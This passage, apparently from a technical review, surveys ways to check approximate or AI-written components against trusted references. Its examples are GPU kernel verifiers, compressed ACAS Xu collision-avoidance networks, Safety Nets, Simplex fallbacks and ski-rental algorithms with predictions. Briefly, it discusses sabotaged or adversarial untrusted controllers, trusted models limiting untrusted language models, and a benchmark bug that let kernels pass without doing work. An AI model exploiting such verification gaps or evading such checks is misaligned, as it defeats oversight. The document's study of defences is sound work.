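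A kernel runs as many threads at once, and their order could affect the result. Volta checks for data races, in which two threads use the same memory in no fixed order and at least one of them writes to it. Driscoll and colleagues proved that if there are no races, every order gives the same formulas, so Volta only needs to check one. Volta found races in three of the seven kernels in a well-known NVIDIA tutorial.

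In tests on a machine with 995 gigabytes of memory, Volta took less than three minutes per kernel. It verified three matrix-multiplication kernels written by Anthropic's Claude Code and a convolution kernel that language models had improved over 13 rounds until the kernel ran 1.8 times as fast as PyTorch.

Volta covers only some kernels. The array sizes must be fixed in advance, and the data must not affect which instructions run or which memory they use, so it can't check sorting. It also can't handle square roots, and it compares only the first block of threads in each program, assuming that the others behave the same way.

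Volta detected only 9 of the 82 bugs in Vu and Tan's study, often because the kernel used an instruction Volta didn't support. Vu and Tan's own checker, RACER, also uses symbolic execution but compares all the blocks. Of the 2,408 kernels they tested, RACER proved equivalence at least once and found no sign of a bug for 70.5%. It could not run another 20.7%. Each proof applies only to the array sizes and settings checked.

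Both checkers use exact arithmetic, so they can treat two programs as equivalent even when rounding makes their outputs differ. In the softmax example, if *x*₁ is 100, e^100 is too large for the usual 32-bit format and the reference fails, while the fast version works. In other cases, the fast version could be the one that fails. Exact arithmetic also leaves out NaNs, the most common source of failure in Shah and Shrestha's audit. A proof of this kind therefore doesn't replace numerical tests.

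### Having AI write the proof

A proof assistant can handle more complicated arguments, but someone has to write the proof. *ProofWright* (Chatterjee, Zagieboylo et al., 2025) used language models to write proofs about kernels that other models had written. It proved that 74% of the kernels used memory safely and had no data races, taking about three minutes per kernel. It was able to prove that a kernel computed the right function for only 14%, all of which treat each number separately.

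*LARK* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) starts with a model of the graphics processor, written in the proof assistant Lean, that includes what each instruction does. A fixed program translates each new kernel into that model. After Lean confirms that the kernel has no data races, AI agents divide it into segments and prove that the segments together compute the same function as the PyTorch reference. An agent's mistake can make a proof fail but can't make Lean accept a wrong kernel.

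The language model GLM 5.3 completed proofs for 10 of 12 simple kernels written in NVIDIA's low-level language, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so for all five that combined several operations. Zhang and colleagues introduced 42 small errors into verified kernels, and LARK rejected every one.

The researchers then tried ten kernels from libraries for running language models. LARK verified nine and found a data race in the tenth. The race was harmless because the kernel discarded the value it read, but LARK rejects every kernel with a race. To fit the kernels into LARK, the researchers had to make small changes to what nine of the ten compute, such as reading a 64-bit index as 32 bits, so the proofs apply to the changed versions.

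GLM 5.3 used an average of 315 million input tokens and 8 million output tokens for each successful proof of a simple kernel. Opus 5.5 used about 107 million and 1.7 million for each combined kernel. That may be reasonable for a kernel that will run on thousands of processors for months, but it is far too expensive for each of 3,000 candidates. Developers can save money by using cheap tests to pick the best candidate and attempting a proof only for that one.

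LARK, like Volta, is limited to exact arithmetic, and it leaves rounding to ordinary tests. It also assumes unlimited memory, so it doesn't rule out writing past the end of an array.

### When the trusted part is wrong

Each of these checks relies on a reference, a definition of "correct", and the checker's own code. Researchers have found errors in all three.

*Kevin* (2025), which describes a model trained to write kernels, reports a bug in KernelBench. The benchmark ran the reference first, then reused the memory containing its output for the new kernel's output, so the right answers could already be in place even if the new kernel did nothing.

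Errors in a checker can also hide good work. Agarwal and colleagues found ten errors in their own measurements, two of which had hidden real successes. In one case, they had accidentally given the reference and the new kernel different random weights, which made three correct kernels appear wrong by 140%. They caught four of the ten by running a known-good kernel through the whole process.

One of Shah and Shrestha's own kernels failed the test on other shapes because it didn't check that two of its inputs had matching sizes. They had to add this check to both the kernel and the reference, which changed the verdict from "failed" to "not applicable". The repair was sensible because the operation has no meaning when the sizes differ. But it shows that people can change a verdict by editing the reference, so those edits need to be reviewed as carefully as the kernel.

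A reference is also less useful if it contains the same mistake as the kernel. Vu and Tan found tests that had missed bugs for this reason. An AI agent drafted some of their own references under their direction. If one model writes both the kernel and the reference, it may make the same mistake about the task in both, and even a perfect equivalence checker would then accept the kernel.

With LARK, people have to trust only a short list of things, which they can review before any kernel arrives. The list includes Lean itself and the model of the processor, which Zhang and colleagues compared with real hardware. It also includes the Lean version of the PyTorch reference, which an AI agent writes. The only evidence that this version is right is tests against the original.

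## Can a trusted fallback make an unproven approximation safe?

When the reference is a finite table, people can check an approximation against it much more thoroughly than they can test most GPU kernels. A trusted component, called a fallback, can then take over wherever they find that the approximation is wrong or cannot show that it is safe. Researchers have studied this closely for ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft.

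### From a table to 45 networks

ACAS Xu describes an encounter with seven numbers: the distance and direction to the other aircraft, its heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advice. Once a second, the system either reports that the aircraft is clear of conflict or advises a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

Engineers computed the scores by dynamic programming, which works backward from the end of an encounter. They score the final states first, with a heavy penalty for a collision. The score for giving advice *a* in an earlier state *s* is then

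*Q*(*s*, *a*) = −cost(*s*, *a*) + the average, over the states that could come next, of the best score available there.

The cost term discourages unnecessary alerts.

*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* describes how engineers shrank the table, which originally took up hundreds of gigabytes. They removed states in regions where the scores change smoothly, which made the table about 180 times smaller, but the remaining 120 million states still needed more than 2 gigabytes. Modern hardware can hold that much, but certifying new hardware for aircraft is slow and expensive, so the engineers wanted something under 120 megabytes that would run on existing equipment.

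Decision trees of up to 100 megabytes gave different advice from the table in more than 6% of states. A neural network with about 600,000 parameters took up 2.4 megabytes and gave different advice in 2.02% of states.

Two pieces of advice often have nearly equal scores, so a tiny error can reverse their order. The engineers therefore penalized the network more heavily for underrating the best advice or overrating the rest. With this change, the network reproduced 90–94% of turns correctly, up from 72–74%.

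That network took 50 times as long as a table lookup, so they replaced it with 45 small ones. Each handles one combination of previous advice and time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and running one takes slightly less time than a lookup. In 10 million simulated encounters, the networks were about as safe on average as the table, with aircraft coming dangerously close 1.451 times per 10,000 encounters, compared with 1.472 for the table.

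### What a high overall score can hide

*Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compares five of the 45 networks with the table state by state. It counts states where the table advises no turn separately from states where it advises a turn. The last column below shows what the overall figure would be if the table advised no turn in 95% of states and a turn in the other 5%.

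| Network | Matches the table where no turn is needed | Matches the table where a turn is needed | Overall, with an assumed 95:5 mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.8% | 57.4% | 95.7% |
| 2 | 96.6% | 70.0% | 95.2% |
| 3 | 92.3% | 68.5% | 91.1% |
| 4 | 98.5% | 59.6% | 96.6% |
| 5 | 98.2% | 59.9% | 96.3% |

With this mix, half of the first network's errors fall in the 5% of states that need a turn. The fourth network matches the table most often overall but gets about 40% of the turns wrong. A program that always reported "clear of conflict" would match the table in 95% of states, more than the third network does, but would never prevent a collision.

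The errors have a harmful bias, which was unknown until someone examined them. States that need no turn form large, uniform regions that are easy to learn, while states that need one lie in narrower regions where a small change in the encounter can change the correct advice.

These figures probably overstate the danger. Any difference counts as an error, even a weak left turn in place of a strong one. The system also gives new advice every second, so a network can turn earlier or later than the table and still avoid a collision. The tables in the 2026 comparison have almost 450 million states in total, compared with 120 million in the 2018 table, so part of the gap between 57–70% and the earlier 90–94% may come from comparing the networks with a different version of the table.

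### Proving chosen properties of the network

One response is to keep the network and prove that it never makes certain mistakes. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) did this for some properties of the ACAS Xu networks. It proved, for example, that a network always reports "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away, and never reports it if that aircraft is close and on a collision course.

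Each of the 45 networks contains 300 nodes that output max(0, *z*), where *z* is a weighted sum of the node's inputs plus a constant. A node is "on" if *z* is positive and "off" otherwise. Once we know which nodes are on, the whole network is a linear function, which is easy to check. But 300 nodes have 2³⁰⁰ possible on-off patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

A network with two such nodes shows how a proof works. Suppose its output is

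max(0, *x*) + max(0, 1 − *x*),

and we want to prove that this is at most 2 whenever *x* is between 0 and 2. There are four patterns:

- If both nodes are on, the output is *x* + (1 − *x*) = 1.
- If only the first is on, the output is *x*, which is at most 2.
- If only the second is on, *x* must be 0, so the output is 1.
- Both can't be off, because *x* would have to be at most 0 and at least 1.

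Reluplex avoids checking most of the patterns. It searches for an input that breaks the property. At first it allows some nodes to have outputs that don't fit their inputs, then it repairs these one at a time. It splits the problem into "on" and "off" cases only when repairs aren't enough. If the search rules out every possibility, the property holds for all allowed inputs. Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so any method of this kind will probably take too long on some networks.

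Many newer tools calculate a range for each node instead. In the example, the first node is at most 2 and the second at most 1, so the output is at most 3. That bound is too loose to prove the property, because the two nodes can't both be at their highest for the same *x*. Splitting the inputs at *x* = 1 gives a bound of 1 + 1 = 2 on the lower half and 2 + 0 = 2 on the upper half, which completes the proof. The tool that won the 2026 competition for network verifiers combines a more precise version of this calculation with repeated splitting.

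*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the networks used in the competition. The ACAS Xu networks have about 13,000 parameters each. The largest network, an image classifier, has 138 million, about half as many as the chess network that imitates Stockfish.

A network's size is only a rough guide to how hard it is to verify, because the properties to be proved also differ. For two small image transformers with about 70,000 parameters, the tools had to prove only that changing each pixel by at most 1/255 of its range would leave the label the same. Ladner and colleagues still describe network verification as an open problem.

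Many verifiers also ignore rounding, as the formula checks on GPU kernels do. In earlier competitions, the organizers accepted counterexamples that slightly violated the stated limits, so one tool could prove a property while another received credit for a counterexample to it. In 2026 they stopped counting such counterexamples against a proof, but rounding can still change the verdict in very close cases.

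A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it. If a tool reports that none exists, people usually have to trust the tool. Vibecheck, which came second in the 2026 competition, is largely the work of an AI coding assistant that its developers used for two months. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong verdict and awards 10 for a right one, which discourages carelessness, but it can catch a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample.

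### Why proven properties may not prevent collisions

The people who choose which properties to prove can choose the wrong ones. Boniol and colleagues tested the table itself against ten properties from the Reluplex work. The table violated four of them for at least one value of the previous advice, and the researchers confirmed the violations by looking up the states concerned. A perfect copy of the table would violate them too. Either those properties demand too much or the table is wrong in those states, and engineers have to decide which before a proof about the network is much use.

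Checking a property of a single piece of advice also doesn't show what happens over a whole encounter. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, checked whole encounters under favorable assumptions: perfect sensors, an aircraft that followed every instruction immediately, and another aircraft that flew straight at a constant speed.

They worked backward from collisions:

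1. They divided all the possible collision states into about 1.27 million groups.
2. For each group, they calculated which states could have led to it one second earlier.
3. They rounded those states to a grid and ran the networks on them. They kept the states where the networks would have given the advice that led to the collision.
4. They repeated this until no states were left or the aircraft were far enough apart for the encounter to be just beginning.

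The search usually found a collision within a minute. The researchers then replayed the encounters without rounding, and the original networks collided as well.

In one case, the aircraft was already moving out of the path of a faster one behind it, and the system turned it back into that path. In another, the advice changed from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision. At that moment, the direction to the other aircraft crossed the point directly behind, where the angle jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. Bak and Tran suspect this jump caused the error.

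Random simulation rarely finds such cases. In encounters at a constant relative altitude, 1.5 million random trials produced about 17 collisions on average. When the relative altitude was changing, the same number of trials produced an average of 0.07 collisions, or one in about 21 million trials.

The paper's title attributes the collisions to the compression, but the tests ran only the networks, so they don't show whether the table would have avoided the same collisions. Many of the collisions involved a slow aircraft and a much faster one. When Bak and Tran considered only aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, they proved in about 32 minutes that the system with rounded inputs was safe.

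That proof depends on the rounding. A network that receives only rounded inputs behaves like a large table, so people can check it by running it on every entry, without analyzing its nodes. This works for any type of network.

### Storing the disagreements

If people can run the network on every entry in the original table, they can also record every mistake. A Safety Net is a small table of the states where the network's output differs from the original table's. The system checks the Safety Net first and uses the network only if the state isn't there.

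The network's accuracy then affects the size of the system but not whether the advice is right. Even a sabotaged network would do no harm at the listed states, because the comparison would have found every wrong answer and the small table would override each one.

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, from the German Aerospace Center, tests the idea on two simplified, open-source systems, one for advising turns and one for advising climbs and descents.

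| | Turns | Climbs and descents |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| States | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| States where the network matches the table | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Stored disagreements | About 7,500 | About 810,000 |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the stored disagreements | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

(1 MiB is slightly more than a megabyte.)

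Both systems would fit in the memory of current aircraft computers. On a workstation, they took less than a tenth of a millisecond per answer, and the limit is one second. They could also help with certification. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks developers to bound how much worse a network might do on new inputs than on its training data, and statistical bounds are usually too loose for large networks. Here the developers can test every allowed input in advance, so no input would be new when the system is in use.

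The savings in space are smaller than the paper's comparison suggests. The researchers compare these sizes with at least 4,096 MiB for the full ACAS Xu table, which covers many more states. These Safety Nets also supply only the best advice, without the scores. A plain list with one byte per state could store the same advice in about 2.1 MiB for turns and 35 MiB for climbs and descents, less than the Safety Nets need. The researchers estimate that storing the disagreements more compactly would reduce the Safety Net for climbs and descents to about 20 MiB.

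The experiment shows that the guarantee can be achieved, but not yet that a network is the best way to save space. Networks may be more useful for the full system, where the researchers estimate that a single part could have 1.2 billion states. They expect that system's Safety Net to be considerably larger than the one in the experiment.

### The gap between grid points

Real aircraft can be between grid points. The simplified system for turns uses 41 values for the direction to the other aircraft, one every 9 degrees if they are evenly spaced. Rounding can then change the direction by up to 4.5 degrees, which at a distance of 50,000 feet shifts the other aircraft's assumed position sideways by about 3,900 feet.

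An error that large matters less at long range, because the system will give new advice many times before the aircraft meet. But the guarantee covers only the advice for the rounded state, and that advice may be wrong for the actual state.

Damour and colleagues, who introduced Safety Nets in 2021, instead divided the possible encounters into boxes and used verification tools to prove that the network's advice was consistent with the table's throughout each box. If a proof failed, they stored the table's entries for that box. This method covers the space between grid points, but the proofs are much harder than running the network once per point. They did it only for aircraft at the same altitude, each flying at one fixed speed, and still needed 304,000 boxes.

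### Compressing the table exactly

Boniol and colleagues replaced the approximation with binary decision diagrams, which store the table's advice in a form that works like a flowchart of yes-or-no questions about the state. When two parts of the flowchart are identical, the diagram stores that part once and both routes lead to it.

For example, take the rule "yes if *x* and *y* are both true, or if *y* and *z* are both true". A flowchart that tests *x* first has to test *y* on both branches. If it tests *y* first, it can return "no" at once when *y* is false, and otherwise it only needs to test whether *x* or *z* is true.

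The order of the questions matters as much for the real table. The researchers wrote each state as 30 binary digits. Their first ordering produced a diagram with 902,180 nodes for one of the five tables, and an automatic search then found an ordering that reduced it to 483,638. They also numbered the grid so that neighboring values differ in only one binary digit, because neighboring states usually have the same advice.

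| | Size of each of the five tables |
|---|---|
| Original table, with scores | 944 MB |
| One byte of advice per state | About 90 MB |
| Networks, with errors | About 0.5 MB |
| Decision diagram, exact | 1.8 to 2.8 MB |

The five diagrams together take up about 12 megabytes, a tenth of the limit the engineers set in 2018. The researchers tested the finished program on every entry in the table. It took an average of 0.45 microseconds per answer on a desktop computer, compared with 1.58 for the networks, and its speed advantage was much larger on small embedded computers.

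The researchers also used the diagrams to test the ten properties on the full table. This was easy because each property is itself a set of yes-or-no conditions, so a standard operation on the diagrams either shows that no state breaks it or produces one that does.

The main limitation is that the diagrams store no scores. ACAS Xu needs scores when several aircraft are nearby, because it combines the scores for each before choosing. It also averages scores over several possible positions when its sensors are uncertain. The diagrams can therefore replace the table only for a single nearby aircraft whose position is known well enough. The researchers expect adding scores to make the diagrams much larger.

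For that narrower task, the exact version is a better choice than a network with a Safety Net because it is small and fast and has no disagreements to store. The engineers' choice of an approximation was sensible in 2018 because earlier exact methods had not compressed the table enough. But people who use an approximation should check from time to time whether they still need it.

### When nobody can list the cases

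Exact compression and Safety Nets both require someone to go through every state. A robot that drives along a sidewalk has too many possible situations for that. The Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered, protects such a system as it runs. It has three parts:

- a fast or capable controller that nobody has verified, such as a neural network
- a verified controller that keeps the system safe but may perform less well
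- a decision module that chooses which one is in control.

*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich et al., 2025) gives a simple rule for switching from an unverified controller to a verified one. The decision module predicts where the system will be after one step under the unverified controller, and allows the step only if the verified controller could still recover from there without breaking a safety limit. After a switch, the verified controller stays in charge for a minimum time, because rapid switching between two controllers can make a system unstable even if each is stable on its own.

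Suppose a car is moving toward a wall at 10 meters per second, and the verified controller simply brakes at 5 meters per second squared. It needs

*v*² / 2*b* = 10² / (2 × 5) = 10 meters

to stop. The decision module checks ten times a second. If the wall is 10.5 meters away and the unverified controller proposes to keep going, the car will be 9.5 meters away at the next check, which is too late to stop. The decision module therefore brakes now.

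The rule works the same way whether the unverified controller makes random errors, has an unknown bias or is optimized to hit the wall.

### What the guarantee assumes

Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, state the assumptions formally for a design meant for self-driving cars:

1. The check is sound, so it never approves an unsafe action.
2. The system starts in a state where a safe action is available, and taking that action always leads to another such state.
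3. The system stays within the conditions for which the engineers proved the first two assumptions.

The second assumption can fail for aircraft. In one of Bak and Tran's encounters, the system advised a turn as soon as the other aircraft came into range, but its own aircraft was too slow to get out of the way. A fallback has to take over while some available action still avoids a collision, which in this encounter would have required a longer range.

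The third assumption depends on how well the engineers' equations describe the real world. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) reports that predicting one step ahead was enough in a simulation that used the same equations as the proof. It then uses a more realistic simulation to find out how far ahead the decision module would have to predict on a real robot.

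The guarantee also covers only the safety limit that the engineers wrote down, which is that their delivery robot must stay within a meter of its planned path. A controller could obey that limit and still deliver every parcel to the wrong house.

### Why the fallback takes over too often

Engineers can rarely calculate exactly which states the verified controller can recover from. If they count an unrecoverable state as recoverable, the system is unsafe. So they count only the states they have proved recoverable, and the decision module treats all the others as dangerous.

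Suppose the engineers in the car example can prove only that the brakes will achieve 2.5 meters per second squared, because the road might be wet. The rule then requires 20 meters to stop instead of 10. On a dry road, the verified controller will take control at twice the necessary distance from the wall, even if the unverified controller was about to brake safely.

The calculation adds more caution. To prove that a set of starting states is safe, a program follows the set forward in time and encloses it in a simple shape at each step. The shape includes some states that the system can't reach, and these accumulate, so a proof can fail even when every real path is safe.

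Self-driving cars have a similar problem with their sensors. Bansal and colleagues build on an earlier design whose verified part uses laser measurements and is certain to detect an obstacle at distance *x* only if the obstacle is at least *kx* + *b* tall, where *k* and *b* depend on the equipment. If *k* is 0.01 and *b* is 0.2 meters, for example, the verified part is certain to detect an obstacle 0.7 meters tall only within 50 meters. A car that brakes at 5 meters per second squared must then stay below about 80 kilometers per hour to be sure of stopping in time. The earlier design could respond to a missed obstacle only by stopping completely, and Bansal and colleagues say that this conservative design could reduce performance substantially even when the learned part made no mistakes.

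One proposal is to let the learned part try again when the check rejects an action. The verified part sends back the limit that the action would have broken, and the learned part proposes another action. The verified part takes over only if the check rejects that one too. This doesn't weaken the guarantee, because every action either passes the sound check or comes from the verified part.

Jäger and colleagues (2026) reduce early switching in two ways. First, before the robot runs, they calculate a separate set of recoverable states for each narrow range of curves in the path. The decision module uses only the curves just ahead, so a sharp bend elsewhere doesn't restrict the robot on a straight stretch. Second, they verify several backup controllers with different settings and let the neural network continue as long as at least one of them could recover. The decision took 0.028 milliseconds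 on average and 4.13 at most, less than a tenth of the time available.

Other methods avoid a sudden switch but have drawbacks. A safety filter changes an unsafe action as little as possible, but it can turn on and off rapidly near the limit, which wears out motors. Blending the two controllers' commands is smoother, but the commands can cancel each other out, and the mixture is harder to prove safe.

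Some researchers apply a related idea to language models by using a weaker, trusted model to limit what a more capable, untrusted one can do.

### Verifying a fast model against a slow one

A fallback needs a definition of "safe" that a computer can check, and human approval doesn't provide one. In 2018 Christiano proposed using a slow model as the definition. Developers would first train a model of a thoughtful person's judgement, making it as reliable as they could even if it was slow. They would then train a fast model and prove that it never did anything the slow model would judge catastrophic.

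This moves part of the problem to the slow model, which could itself be wrong. Christiano still thought it was progress because the slow model never has to run while the system is in use, so developers can spend far more computation making it reliable.

He also saw a use for it in amplification, where a person and copies of a model together act as the teacher for the next model. If developers had a trusted model of the first, simplest teacher, they could verify the first student against it, use that student to build the next teacher, and repeat the process. They might get the first trusted model by limiting it to a narrow range of questions, or by replacing the person with a simple, explicit set of reasoning rules.

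Shah objected that most verification methods assume unlimited, fast access to the definition of correct behavior, whereas a person's judgement is slow and expensive. He expected a worst-case guarantee to need orders of magnitude more queries than training does, and the ratio to grow with the complexity of the environment.

Building the Safety Net for climbs and descents required the right answer for 36.5 million states. A table supplies those answers almost instantly, but a person who took five minutes over each would need about 1,500 years of full-time work. Verifying the Safety Net needed no more answers than training, but only because the engineers had trained the networks on every state. Shah granted that his objection is weaker when the training data covers everything that can happen, though training then becomes very expensive.

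Christiano replied that the definition doesn't have to be fast. If the slow model takes somewhat more computation than the fast one, he expected verification to take only somewhat more computation too. A learned slow model also has an advantage over a person, because a verifier can analyze its formulas and doesn't have to query it one input at a time. Reluplex checks infinitely many encounters this way. But the verifier would have to handle two networks at once, and the slow one might be much larger than any network in the 2026 competition.

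He also suggested making the verifier's task easier by proving more than necessary. In the two-node example, the first bound of 3 allowed both nodes to be at their highest values at once, which no real input can cause. If a network is safe even against an imaginary attacker who can do such impossible things, it is also safe against real inputs, and the proof may be much shorter. The network needs some margin for this to work, so developers would have to train it with the proof in mind.

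How much effort verification takes may therefore depend on how demanding the property is. Matching the collision-avoidance table in every state leaves no margin for error. Christiano hoped for properties that are easy to satisfy, meaning that a random model would have them or that almost any model would have them after a small change. If the task is hard and the safety property is easy to satisfy, verification might add little to the effort of training. Shah thought defining the property was the bigger obstacle, because people can't write down what they want from a general AI system, and a learned definition has to be right even on inputs that nobody has judged.

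## What does it cost to assume the worst?

Guarding against a bad approximation worsens performance even when the approximation is good. A car with a cautious fallback, for example, brakes earlier than it has to on a dry road. Computer scientists study this loss in a field called algorithms with predictions, which deals with decisions made without knowing the future. A learned model supplies a forecast, which could be wrong in any way.

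In this field, the approximation is the forecast, and the trusted part is usually a simple rule that ignores it and has a known worst case. Researchers judge a way of using the forecast by comparing its cost with the lowest cost possible in hindsight. If *x* is what really happens and *y* is the forecast, the two standard measures are

consistency = the largest value of cost(*x*, *x*) / best(*x*), for any *x*,

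robustness = the largest value of cost(*x*, *y*) / best(*x*), for any *x* and *y*.

Consistency measures performance when the forecast is exactly right, and robustness measures it when an adversary may have chosen the forecast. Lower is better for both, and 1 is perfect.

### Renting or buying skis

In the field's standard example, a skier can rent skis for 1 a day or buy them for 100, but doesn't know how long the season will last. In hindsight, the cheapest choice is to rent if the season is shorter than 100 days and to buy on the first day if it is longer. The same problem arises when a computer is idle. Staying awake uses power continuously, like renting, while going to sleep means using a fixed amount of energy once to wake up, like buying.

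Without a forecast, the best fixed plan is to rent for 99 days and buy on day 100. The skier then spends at most 199 when 100 would have been enough, a ratio of 1.99. Any other purchase day gives a higher ratio if the season ends that evening. Buying on day 50 would cost 149 when 50 was enough, and buying on day 150 would cost 249 when 100 was enough.

A skier who fully trusts the forecast buys skis on day 1 if the forecast is for 100 days or more, and otherwise rents every day. When the forecast is right, the skier spends as little as possible. But if the forecast is for a long season and the snow melts after one day, the skier has spent 100 instead of 1. If the forecast is for a short season and the snow lasts, there is no limit to how much rent the skier could pay.

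Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina (2024) proposed a compromise in *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions*, which first appeared in 2018. It uses a trust parameter *L* between 0 and 1. The skier buys on day 100*L* if the forecast is for at least 100 days, and on day 100/*L* if it is for fewer. Consistency is then at most 1 + *L* and robustness at most 1 + 1/*L*, so a smaller *L* means more trust in the forecast.

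With *L* = 0.5, the skier buys on day 50 after a long forecast and on day 200 after a short one.

| Season (days) | Lowest possible cost | Ignoring the forecast | *L* = 0.5, long forecast | *L* = 0.5, short forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | 49 | 49 | 49 | 49 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 149 | 50 |
| 99 | 99 | 99 | 149 | 99 |
| 100 | 100 | 199 | 149 | 100 |
| 199 | 100 | 199 | 149 | 199 |
| 200 | 100 | 199 | 149 | 299 |
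| 1,000 | 100 | 199 | 149 | 299 |

If a forecast of a long season is right, the skier pays 149, which is 50 less than without a forecast but 49 more than with complete trust. The extra 49 is rent paid before buying, and it limits the loss if the forecast is wrong. In the worst cases, the season ends on day 50 despite a long forecast and the skier pays 149 instead of 50, or it reaches day 200 despite a short forecast and the skier pays 299 instead of 100. Both are just under three times the lowest possible cost.

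How good the bargain is depends on how often the forecast is wrong. Yoshinaga and Kawase (2026), in *Analyzing the effect of prediction accuracy on the distributionally-robust competitive ratio*, build on a formula for the worst average ratio when the forecast is wrong with probability δ:

(1 − δ) × consistency + δ × robustness.

The last two columns below apply this formula to the skier.

| *L* | Forecast right | Forecast arbitrarily wrong | Average if 1% are wrong | Average if 10% are wrong |
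|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no trust) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 1.52 | 1.65 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 11 | 1.20 | 2.09 |
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 101 | 2.01 | 11.01 |

If 1% of forecasts are wrong in the most harmful way, no value of *L* brings the average guarantee below about 1.2. At that error rate, trusting the forecast almost completely is no better than ignoring it. Yoshinaga and Kawase also found that when the skier may randomize and the forecast is a range of days, the forecast sometimes has to reach a critical accuracy before it improves the guarantee at all.

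### Why the trade-off cannot be avoided

*Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms* (Wei and Zhang, 2020) gives a short proof that no fixed plan avoids this trade-off. Suppose the forecast is for 365 days, and the skier wants to spend at most 150 if it is right.

1. The skier has to buy at some point, because renting for the whole season would cost 365.
2. Buying on day *t* brings the total to *t* − 1 + 100, so *t* can be no later than 51.
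3. Now suppose the forecast is wrong and the season ends on day *t*. The skier has spent *t* + 99 when *t* would have been enough.
4. The ratio is 1 + 99/*t*. Since *t* is at most 51, the ratio is at least 2.94.

This limit approaches 3 as the price of skis rises, and the same argument gives 1 + 1/*L* for other values of *L*. The long and short seasons look identical until the day the skier buys, so a better way of using the same forecast can't help.

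Choosing the purchase day at random does help on average. It lowers the best ratio without a forecast from about 2 to 1.58. With a robustness of 3, it improves consistency from 1.5 to about 1.22. But Wei and Zhang proved that there is a limit here too. If robustness is *r*, then

consistency ≥ *r* ln(1 + 1/(*r* − 1)).

These averages also assume that whoever controls the length of the season can't see the skier's random choice.

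Simply tossing a coin at the start to decide whether to trust the forecast completely or ignore it would not limit the skier's expected cost. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a mixture of strategies has no limit on its cost if one of those strategies has none. Even a 1% chance of renting for 100,000 days adds 1,000 days' rent to the expected cost.

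The skier's dilemma also arises in other problems. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms for Online Vertex Cover* (2026) studies a network that appears piece by piece, in which points must be selected so that every connection has at least one selected end. When all the connections meet at one central point, selecting the outer points one at a time is like renting and selecting the center is like buying, so the same lower bound applies.

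### Guarantees for the forecast at hand

Consistency and robustness both measure a plan's performance on the least favorable forecast, so a plan can have the best possible pair of values and still waste money on other forecasts. *Prediction-Specific Design of Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Li, Christianson and Li, 2025) shows that the 2018 plan does this and gives the best purchase day for each forecast. Here are three examples with *L* = 0.5.

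| Forecast | 2018 plan | Ratio if right | Ratio at worst | New plan | Ratio if right | Ratio at worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | Buy on day 200 | 1 | 2.99 | Buy on day 100 | 1 | 1.99 |
| 110 days | Buy on day 50 | 1.49 | 2.98 | Buy on day 111 | 1.10 | 2.10 |
| 365 days | Buy on day 50 | 1.49 | 2.98 | Buy on day 50 | 1.49 | 2.98 |

When the forecast is 60 days, waiting until day 200 to buy has no advantage over the ordinary plan of buying on day 100, because the skier never buys under either plan if the forecast is right. Part of the apparent cost of caution therefore came from the plan rather than the problem itself, though the full cost remains when the forecast is 365 days.

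In simulated seasons, the new plan had a lower average ratio than both the 2018 plan and the plan that ignores forecasts. Li and colleagues also tested a randomized version on records of a smartphone's idle periods, when the device must choose when to sleep. It did best except when the forecasts were very accurate. In that case, trusting them blindly worked better, so the protection worsened results on real data.

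### Forecasts that include their own uncertainty

A single number can be a poor forecast even if the forecaster knows a lot. Suppose a ski season is equally likely to last 2 days or 200. The average, 101 days, is far from both. Cui and Dinitz (2026), in *Ski Rental with Distributional Predictions of Unknown Quality*, instead use a forecast that gives a probability for every possible length. They measure its error as the average number of days the predicted lengths must shift to match the true probabilities. The skier doesn't know how large this error is.

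With skis that cost 100, their method works as follows.

1. Find the best number of days to rent before buying if the forecast were exactly right.
2. Wait another 10 days, the square root of 100, before buying.
3. Find the first day after which the forecast gives the season at most a 10% chance of continuing. If this comes before the end of the rental period in step 1, count the 10 extra days from here instead.

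Waiting before buying skis adds at most 10 to the rent and protects against buying just before the season ends. If the error averages one day, it can reach 10 days or more in at most one season in ten. A wasted purchase costs 100, so such mistakes add roughly another 10 on average. A shorter wait would save rent but allow more wasted purchases.

Cui and Dinitz compare the result with the best plan for someone who knows the true probabilities. If skis cost *b*, the extra cost is on the order of √*b* when the forecast is right and never more than the order of *b* log *b*. For *b* = 100, these are 10 and about 460, ignoring constant factors. Ignoring the forecast and buying on the first day would lose at most 100, so this method gives weaker worst-case protection. They prove that any method that does as well with a correct forecast must risk a loss of the same order with a bad one. A more informative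 forecast doesn't remove this trade-off.

### When arbitrary advice is no better than a coin toss

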